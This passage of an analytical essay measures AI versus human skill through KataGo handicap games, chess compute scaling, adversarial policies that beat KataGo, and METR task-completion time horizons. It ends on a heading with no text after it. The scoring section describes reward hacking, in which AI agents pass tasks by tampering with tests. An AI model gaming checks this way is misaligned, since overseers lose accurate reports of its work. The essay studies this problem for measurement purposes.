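Three games are too few to estimate Shin's strength against KataGo at two stones precisely. He won two, so the 95% range for his true win rate runs from about 9% to 99%, or from 390 Elo points behind KataGo at that handicap to 830 points ahead. If his true win rate were 9%, he would still win at least two games out of three about 2% of the time, and if it were 99%, he would still lose at least one about 3% of the time. Narrowing the range to ten percentage points either way would take about 100 games. Shin said he couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently at this handicap.

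Other two-stone games provide a little more evidence. FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, regularly gives professionals two stones on a public server. Morse says it wins about 90% of these games, perhaps slightly less against the very best players. A player with a 10% chance per game would win at least two games out of three only 2.8% of the time. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that, before playing KataGo, Shin said he had never beaten a similarly strong program at two stones in practice.

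Either luck or the playing conditions could explain the difference. The games against FineArt are casual and allow one minute a move, whereas Shin had five hours, months of preparation and prize money to play for. He also knew which program he would face and could study it on his own computer. His chance in this match was probably well above 10%, and it would probably have been lower in fast games.

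Few earlier matches were played at two stones. In December 2019 Lee Sedol ended his career with three games against HanDol, a program from the South Korean company NHN. He won the first at two stones after HanDol misread a simple capture, lost the second on even terms and lost the third at two stones. HanDol received normal komi in the handicap games, so Lee's head start was only about 11 points. Two games called "two-stone handicap" can therefore differ by more than half a stone.

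A test in Seoul in April 2026 used weaker professionals and much shorter time limits. Code Name: BlueSpot's *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026), the organizers' announcement, describes seven games against players ranked roughly 313th to 446th in the world, with five minutes each plus overtime. The AI ran on one graphics card, and the handicap changed by one stone after every game. Professionals lost twice at five stones, and one won at four. A lead of four or five stones over these players in fast games is compatible with a lead of two over Shin in slow games, because a lead measured in stones depends heavily on the opponent and the time limit.

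The match with Shin also lets us check the AlphaGo ratings. If two stones make him and KataGo equal, and a stone is worth 370 points, KataGo's lead is about 750 points. AlphaGo Zero's lead over Lee Sedol was supposedly 1,690. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so nobody can play it against KataGo, but if the two are equally strong, Shin would have to be 940 points better than Lee was in 2016, enough to win more than 99 games in 100 against him. Even if Shin's true win rate at two stones were only 9%, he would have to be about 550 points better than Lee, enough to win 96 games in 100.

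Such a difference between two of the best players in history is hard to believe. Ratings from games between related programs probably overstate the programs' lead over people, as Silver and colleagues warned. The rate of 370 points a stone may be too high for the same reason. If a stone is worth less when a person plays a program, KataGo's lead over Shin is less than 750 points.

### Professionals have improved too

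Some of the difference between 2016 and 2026 is real human progress. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have played, then compared the two. The quality of human moves changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo appeared.

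To check whether professionals had simply memorized the program's usual openings, Minkyu Shin and colleagues also recorded when each game first departed from all earlier games in their data. These new moves became more common after 2016 and were better than earlier ones. This suggests that players learned something more general than a list of sequences. But a program rated the moves, so a professional who learns to choose moves that programs rate highly will score higher even where those ratings are mistaken or the choice makes no difference to the result.

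The commentator Park Jung-sang, a professional of the highest rank, drew the same conclusion from the 2026 match. He told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult. Nobody can test that directly, but it means that a stated lead over "the top human" needs a date, because a program that stayed the same from 2016 to 2026 would have lost part of its lead as people learned from programs.

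### How much room is left above KataGo

Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone, or 14 points, of perfect play, and perhaps within 7 or 8 points. His reasons are that the strongest programs can barely beat each other and that the errors in their games are mostly fractions of a point. If he is right, and Shin is 14 to 23 points behind KataGo, then Shin is at most about 37 points, or a little over three stones, behind a perfect player.

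Professionals guessed at something similar long before AlphaGo. As one poster in xela's forum thread remembers it, Go Seigen, perhaps the greatest player of the twentieth century, said that the result of a game against God would be uncertain with a two-stone handicap, and that with three stones he would be quite sure of winning.

Close games between programs are weak evidence of near-perfect play, though. Two programs can share a blind spot, such as the one KataGo had, and their games will still look almost flawless because neither program exploits it.

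### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by training a program, called an adversary, solely to beat a copy of KataGo that never changed. The adversary won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without search, and more than 80% when KataGo searched enough to be close to superhuman.

The adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. KataGo passed while the adversary still had stones inside KataGo's territory. Human players would have agreed that these stones were dead and removed them, but the scoring rules for computer Go counted them as alive. Some Go players therefore dismissed the attack as a technicality.

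That objection doesn't apply to the team's second attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses a huge group in an ordinary capture. The 2023 version of Wang and colleagues' paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, reports that this adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

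The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. *Human games*, a collection of game records from the same team, includes two games in which Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points. He beat the earlier adversary by more than 250 points. If we calculated ratings by chaining head-to-head results, the adversary would be about 600 rating points above KataGo and a novice would be above both, although KataGo would easily beat the novice. No set of ratings can represent this cycle.

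People can also learn the second attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used its method without help from a computer. He beat KataGo when it was examining 100,000 positions a move. On a public server he won 14 games out of 15 against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available there, and he beat it once after giving it nine stones. A top professional with nine stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent.

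A rating measures a player's average strength against a pool of opponents who mostly try to play good Go. Worst-case strength is how well a player does against whoever is best at exploiting its faults. KataGo was superhuman on average but weaker in the worst case than a competent amateur. Its rating still predicted its results well against professionals who didn't know how to exploit it, but was no use for predicting its results against Pelrine.

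Shin didn't use the attack, according to Morse, and it would no longer have worked. KataGo's developers trained the program on the positions it had misjudged, and Morse regards the best-known weaknesses as more or less patched. He expects that many others exist but are harder for people to understand, and he thinks further training would remove each one as it turns up.

Experiments with defences have been less encouraging. Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) and trained a new adversary against each defended program.

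| Defence | Win rate of the new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on positions from the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against fresh adversaries | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

The defences helped against the old attacks, but the new adversaries mostly won with other versions of the same ring attack. This suggests that the programs had learned to recognize particular examples without learning the general rule for when a ring of stones is safe. These tests are about two years older than the match in Seoul, so they don't show whether somebody could train a successful adversary against the KataGo that Shin faced. They do show that a patch against one attack may not fix the underlying fault.

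No person has faced a comparable test. The ring adversary trained for 545 million steps against an opponent that could not adapt, and nobody can copy Shin and play the copy until a weakness appears. Shin would also notice after a game or two that he was losing the same way each time, while KataGo repeats the mistake until somebody retrains it.

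## How much computing power does it take to match a champion?

We can also measure the chess engine Stockfish's lead over Carlsen by how much we would have to cut its computing power before he drew level with it. This measure is a compute equivalence, meaning a difference in skill stated as the factor of computing power that would produce it.

To find it, a tester has the engine play a copy of itself that gets twice as long to think, then converts the score into rating points. Dividing the gap by the points gained per doubling gives the number of doublings, so

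factor of computing power = 2^(gap / points per doubling).

If each doubling of computing power adds 60 points, a gap of 700 points is 11.7 doublings, or a factor of about 3,250, but at 100 points per doubling it is only seven doublings, or a factor of 128. An error in the gap matters just as much. Stockfish's estimated lead of 600 to 900 points over Carlsen gives a factor of about 1,000 to 33,000 at 60 points per doubling.

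### Rating points per doubling

When IBM's engineers planned Deep Blue, they expected 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found a similar rate in the historical record. They compared the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power each used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. In Go, the gain across 104 results since 1990 was 246 points, or 74 per doubling.

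A straight line through sixty years of programs doesn't show how much the rate varies for a single engine. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 online post, Hippke started with Stockfish 8 examining 17.5 million positions a move, which corresponds to a CCRL rating of 3,302. He then halved its thinking time twelve times and had each slower copy play the one before it.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost in the latest halving |
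|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3,288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

Cutting the full-speed engine's computing power by a factor of about 680 lowers its rating by 700 points. A further cut by a factor of only 6 lowers it by another 700. The same rating gap can therefore correspond to very different ratios of computing power, depending on where the gap falls on the rating scale.

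The measurements of individual steps are noisy. Hippke played only 100 games for the first one, and if three-quarters were draws, the margin of error is about 34 points either way. Kominek measured a later part of the curve in the discussion that De Billoëz started. Stockfish 11 examined 537 million positions a move against a copy of itself that examined half as many, and scored 56.4% over 648 games, a gain of 45 points. Kominek's search was much larger than Hippke's, and the gain was three times as big. Chance, the newer engine and Kominek's shuffled starting positions could all contribute to the difference. Hippke also cites a test of another engine, Houdini 3, which kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions a move, while Stockfish 8 fell below that rate at around 1 million.

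Engines that rely on neural networks also gain less from each doubling of search as the amount of search grows. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small network in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. Its rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move. Going from 100 to 1,000 searches added 469 points, or 141 per doubling, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137, or 41 per doubling. Braun measured these ratings against Stockfish 13 with its search limited to a fixed size, so they are not on the human scale.

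### A modern engine on an old computer

In his first experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke tested how old a computer could be and still play chess at world-champion strength. He ran about 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower copies of it and older engines used for calibration, then matched each speed to the processors of a particular year. Stockfish 8 still reached a rating of 2,850, roughly Kasparov's level, at the speed of a 486 PC processor from 1994, three years before Kasparov lost to the supercomputer Deep Blue.

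The first version estimated the speed of old computers from a general measure of processor performance. For the 2021 version, Hippke used speeds that people had measured by running Stockfish on the old machines, which moved the date to 1997. The PC programs of the time didn't reach Kasparov's level until around 2006, so a better program could have reached it about ten years earlier. Hippke calls this a hardware overhang, meaning that computers are already fast enough but the right program doesn't exist yet.

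The dates are approximate, and Hippke warns that the match between speeds and years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few. He also ran Stockfish 8 unchanged, and programmers could probably have made it faster by adapting it to a 1990s processor.

In the table above, Stockfish 8 falls to Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 at about 95,000 positions a move, a cut by a factor of about 190. If CCRL's scale differs from the human one by 100 points, the factor could be as low as 120 or as high as 300. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions every second, so the two programs differ mostly in how well they choose and judge positions. Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, and current versions could presumably match Carlsen's rating with a larger cut.

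### Hardware, algorithms and training

Saying that one player has "100 times the compute" of another can mean three different things. The player may have faster hardware, which performs more operations in the same time. It may have a better algorithm, which plays better with the same number of operations. Or it may have used more computing power in training, before the game, and stored the result in a network that needs less search during play.

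Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, which leaves 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. But programs improved during the same decades in which computers became faster, and a regression on the historical record can't separate the two causes. Their estimate of the effect of computing power therefore probably includes some of the gains from better programming.

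In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke separated the effects of better software and faster hardware by giving an old engine extra time. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Better software was therefore equivalent to about five doublings of computing power, and faster hardware added about three more. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, but expects longer games to give similar results.

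The split between computing power and better software looks different in rating points. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing power raised its rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379 points between the two versions on CCRL's list, but only 30% of the 631 points that Stockfish's developers found by playing versions against each other. I would measure the split in doublings of computing power, because they don't depend on which list is right. Even so, "better software" includes some training, since Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since version 12. An attempt to extend the comparison to older programs failed because Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish.

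*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, using the self-play method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and calculated their ratings from some 700 million games. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of this size, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and measure how far below it each network was.

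Once a network had begun to improve on random play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points, or 150 per doubling, on every board size. Ratings stopped rising once play was perfect. On the largest board, Jones also varied the amount of search during play. A network with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same rating. This held until there was no search left to remove.

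*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), by Neumann and Gros, extended the result to two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes their findings as similar to those for Hex. Neumann and Gros note that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improved very little late in training. If the same law holds for Go and chess, DeepMind could have reached higher ratings in the same training time with networks up to 100 times larger. They leave open whether the law holds there, because Go and chess are much more complex.

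Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, moved almost all the computation into training. Their largest network plays chess without looking ahead. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. To train it, they used Stockfish 16, an engine that does look ahead, to evaluate every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. That came to 15.3 billion evaluations, or about 24 years of work for a single processor.

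The network achieved a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached only 2,299. They suggest that the two groups of opponents may form poorly connected rating pools, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. People also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the network sometimes had trouble finishing won games. Ruoss and colleagues partly fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five looked at least 99% winning. The result is evidence of grandmaster strength against people in fast games, but not in slow ones.

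Two years later, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presented a network that scored 2,374 on the scale where the network of Ruoss and colleagues had scored 2,299. The new network performs 7.6 billion operations a move, while the older one performs 427 billion, or 56 times as many. The saving comes from both design and training, because Monroe and colleagues designed their network around the geometry of the board and trained it on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. Putting the new network into Leela with full search added more than 100 points.

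### What extra time buys a person

A grandmaster can be given more time to think, but not a faster brain. Chess players disagree about whether people or engines gain more from extra time. One contributor to De Billoëz's discussion guessed that engines gain much more. In the thread that Morales started, another contributor guessed that Stockfish's rating on the human scale would be about 200 points lower in slow chess than in blitz, which would mean that people gain more, but added that the data don't exist. Going from blitz at three minutes plus two seconds a move to slow chess at two hours for 40 moves doubles the thinking time nearly five times. If the second guess is right, people gain about 40 more points per doubling than Stockfish does.

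A person couldn't catch up by thinking longer, even if every doubling of thinking time added a generous 60 points without limit. Someone who normally takes three minutes a move would need nearly a week of continuous thought per move to make up 700 points, and fatigue would end the gains long before that. Correspondence players have days for each move, but many use engines, so their games can't show how much extra time helps an unaided player. Shin had five hours against KataGo's 20 seconds a move, but nobody repeated the match with other time limits, so the gain per doubling can't be worked out from it either.

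Outside games, METR gave experts and AI agents equal amounts of time. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues set seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering and collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, so the human score is the best result from several experts working independently. The ratios depend partly on the choice to set zero at the quality of the code everyone started with, but the order of the scores does not.

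The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, so they could try more in the same number of hours. They also ran on models from 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour time horizon, though on different tasks, so experts probably no longer catch up at eight hours. To find out whether people still gain more from each additional hour, researchers would need to run current agents on the same problems with larger budgets.

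Estimates of the brain's computing power are too uncertain to give a useful comparison between human and machine players. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second for estimates based on how neurons signal and learn. The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 800 points at 60 points per doubling, more than the 700-point gap in the example. Even a precise figure wouldn't help much, because we don't know how much of the brain a grandmaster uses to choose a move, or how to count the years of practice that take the place of training. Players of nearly equal strength can also use very different amounts of computation. The two networks that play without search differ by a factor of 56 per move.

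## What does task length in human working time show?

Most work has no opponent and no final score, so the methods that measure a lead in chess or Go don't directly apply. The best-known substitute is METR's time horizon, the task length in human working time at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The time horizon of the leading systems has risen from about 30 seconds, for the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 16 hours in May 2026. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable. It bases task lengths on how long hired professionals take, so the scale is useful for tracking how fast AI systems are gaining on such professionals, but it can't show how the systems compare with the best people.

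### From timed attempts to a horizon

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. People typically make about four attempts at each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded.

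Suppose five people try a task. Two fail, and the other three take 40, 60 and 90 minutes. The product of those times is 216,000, and its cube root is 60, so the task counts as one hour long. The two failures don't affect the length.

METR then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits the same logistic curve as in the Elo formula. The system's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. The time the system takes isn't used in the calculation, though METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

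The two horizons can be far apart. On METR's first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the rest of the curve.

| Task length | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
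| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Because this decline is slow, the horizon is very short when the required success rate is high. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

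The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% standard doesn't address reliability at all. That is a serious objection for an employer who needs work done correctly every time. But a 50% success rate doesn't mean that a system has an even chance on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When a system attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while a model that treated them as independent predicted about 60%. A user who learned which tasks a system can do would therefore find it more dependable than its average suggests.

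### Results up to the ceiling

In January 2026 METR replaced its first suite of 170 tasks with the current one and re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems. The table lists the horizons of five of these systems in minutes.

| System | 50% horizon, first suite | 50% horizon, current suite | Confidence interval, current suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
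| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Both columns cover the same systems, and most of the change came from the tasks. GPT-4's horizon fell while those of the newer systems rose, so measured progress became faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest systems. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Two reasonable samples of software work can therefore give growth rates that differ by a fifth or more. METR also corrected an error in its fitting method in March 2026, so its current estimates aren't identical to those in the table.

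Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview about 16. When METR added Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it also added the warning about values above 16 hours.

Marcus points out that the suite still has plenty of room to measure progress at a higher success rate. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives Mythos an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which is well within the range of METR's tasks. Using the 80% horizon reduces the ceiling problem but doesn't remove it. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, and the curve's slope is also uncertain when the system fails too few tasks.

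Others have extrapolated past the ceiling. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available systems can complete tasks that take humans 30 to 40 hours, in a chart cited by Naam. This figure predicts what METR would find if it had enough long tasks.

METR updated its evaluations on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities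 are still improving exponentially, but the systems are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

### Tasks that require judgment

In one of the judgment tasks, AI systems had to design a new evaluation of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the systems had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

Results on evaluation design are nonetheless improving. Newsroom America reports that METR rated systems of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design above the bar would presumably be useful, unless the bar is something less demanding, such as a competent attempt. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain difficult to establish.

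A likely reason for the difference is how companies train the systems. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for successful results, which is easiest when a program can check them, as it often can in coding and mathematics. Nobody has an equally quick way to check whether a research direction was worth choosing. METR's original tasks also needed automatic scoring, so they came disproportionately from the kind of work that AI systems can be trained on most effectively.

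A horizon therefore applies to one system on one kind of task. A system may finish a coding job that takes a professional a day and still judge a philosophical argument worse than people do, although reading an argument takes far less than a day. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields, human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's researchers found little correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involved understanding videos. A fitted curve would still produce a horizon in such a field, but we would learn very little from changes in it.

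### How good are the human times?

METR's current suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first suite. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31, one fewer than in the first suite, and relies on estimates for the rest. Across the whole current suite, experts supplied 29% of the task lengths. Most of these values may be sensible, but the newest systems are at the long end of the scale, where METR has timed the fewest people.

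In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates how much errors in the human times affect METR's time horizons. METR treats each task's length as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in the lengths widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because some people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded. An error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes could then be anywhere from about an hour and a half to more than eight hours.

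The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or about 6.5 doublings. If the tasks at the upper end should be twice as long, there were 7.5 doublings in the same period, and the doubling time was 13% shorter.

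Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and even perfect timings wouldn't change this. The finding mostly affects systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Their method gives some of these systems horizons outside METR's confidence intervals. They also find that a system with a 15-minute horizon does only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of any length.

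The trend on METR's chart holds up fairly well against this criticism. Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each system an ability score, separate from its horizon. When they rescaled these scores to fit on METR's chart, the scores nearly matched METR's estimates, and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. They think METR's method may in effect measure ability on an interval scale and label it in minutes and hours. If so, the steady rise on the chart is real, but the times on the axis are less accurate than they look, especially for the older systems.

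The tasks available so far take people up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in the same way beyond that. If 100-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 30-hour ones, horizons could rise sharply without much improvement in the systems.

### How the scoring changes the estimate

AI systems sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, for instance by tampering with the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with automatic searches and manual checks, and its reviewers decide whether to change the score.

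For a system near the ceiling, the estimate depends heavily on this decision. Imagine a system that passes 60% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, but does so by cheating in a third of the passes. It then succeeds honestly in 40% of all attempts, cheats in 20% and fails in 40%. If its curve is as steep as Claude Opus 4.5's was on the first suite, the three ways to treat the cheating give these horizons:

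| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Success rate at 16 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% | 32 hours |
| Leave them out | 50% | 16 hours |
| Count them as failures | 40% | 8 hours |

An attempt in which the system cheated can be counted as a failure, left out, or counted as a success, and each choice can be defended. Counting it as a failure underestimates the system's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Leaving it out assumes that the system would have succeeded as often as it did in the other attempts, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting it as a success measures how well the system can satisfy a scoring program, which few people want to know.

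An AI agent can write a program that passes every test without cheating but is still badly documented or hard for others to maintain. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests alone score it. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so the time horizon depends on how much the test tasks simplify real jobs.

### Work inside AI companies

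OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI agents succeed at the work their own staff give them. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for errors in the agents' tools.

Naam compares these horizons with those predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Among the systems METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. Extending that rule to newer systems gives a horizon of about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the original figure, and about 6 hours for Google, 41 times as long. He concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now.

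Part of the gap comes from how the hours are compared. The 9 hours and 6 hours are extrapolations, and METR has measured no 80% horizon that long. METR's task lengths are also the times of people new to the task, while OpenAI's hours may be those of its own researchers, who know its code. If so, and if insiders are 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders, as on METR's own software, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about 2- to 7-fold. Naam allows for a difference of up to ten times between experts and other programmers and replies that the gaps are much larger. But a tenfold difference would leave a factor of only three or four, and METR's results on messy tasks could explain at least some of that.

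The choice of 80% also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for two groups of longer tasks. The last two rows of the table come from a logistic curve drawn through each month's two rates, with each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
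| Rough 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Rough 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. This difference is large, but each curve has only two points, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the lengths of the tasks used to estimate them. Naam's finding that progress at 80% was slow from June to October is compatible with rapid progress at 50%. Both would occur if agents were getting much better at long tasks but kept failing a steady share of short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions or missing information.

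Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents working alone succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. A single time horizon for "research at OpenAI" averages over these kinds of work.

On some very long projects, agents have done better than their measured horizons suggested. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a member of METR's staff, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a huge game to a different platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect. The specifications were also unusually clear, and the compiler had an obvious test, whether it compiled programs correctly. The same systems may therefore have a horizon of minutes for one kind of work and weeks for another.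 Naam's data are the better guide to how much a company can delegate today, while the compiler and browser show what the systems can do when the job is precisely specified.

### Whose hours are they?

Most of the professionals whom METR times on its tasks attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer who hasn't seen the project. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they are an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's own peers. If they are faster than ordinary programmers, an AI system's horizon would be longer if measured in ordinary programmers' working time. But being well educated and good at the job doesn't make them the best in the world, and METR didn't choose them for being the best.

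If we knew how much faster the top human works, we could convert task lengths into that person's working time. For example, if the best programmer takes a quarter of the time that METR's contractors take, a 12-hour horizon would be a 3-hour horizon in that programmer's time. But the programmer's speed advantage would probably differ between tasks and be largest on the hardest ones, where the contractors' times are least certain. Maintainers' times can't be used instead, since the maintainers were fast mainly because they knew the code.

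METR could also calculate horizons for people by scoring their attempts the way it scores those of AI systems. The result would depend mostly on the deadline. A task's length is close to the middle of the times taken by people who completed it, so a typical contractor given eight hours would finish roughly half of the eight-hour tasks. That gives a horizon of about eight hours, or somewhat less if we include people who would never have succeeded. With a 16-hour deadline, the same person's horizon would be up to 16 hours. A programmer four times as fast would have a horizon of about 32 hours with an eight-hour deadline.

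A claim that an AI system has overtaken people in time horizon has no definite meaning without a stated limit on how long the people may work. The system's own working time also matters, because the horizon doesn't reflect it. An agent that finishes a 12-hour task in two hours is faster than the human contractor, but it has the same horizon as an agent that needs the full 12.

A very long horizon would not show that a system's work is better than the best human work. METR grades each attempt as a pass or a fail, so a solution far better than anyone has written before gets the same mark as one that just meets the requirements. A system with a 1,000-hour horizon could do jobs that take a professional about six months of full-time work. This requires more than the ability to keep working for a long time, since METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. Such a system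 would change the economy enormously, but its work could still be of ordinary professional quality.

The scale also can't include tasks that professionals can't do at all. If only one mathematician in the world can find a certain proof, the contractors will never finish it, so there is no typical human time to record. An expert could only guess how long it would take people who can't do it. Part of the difference between the best people and good professionals is that the best can do some tasks the others couldn't finish in any amount of time.

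## Where do people stand on scales fitted to AI benchmark results?

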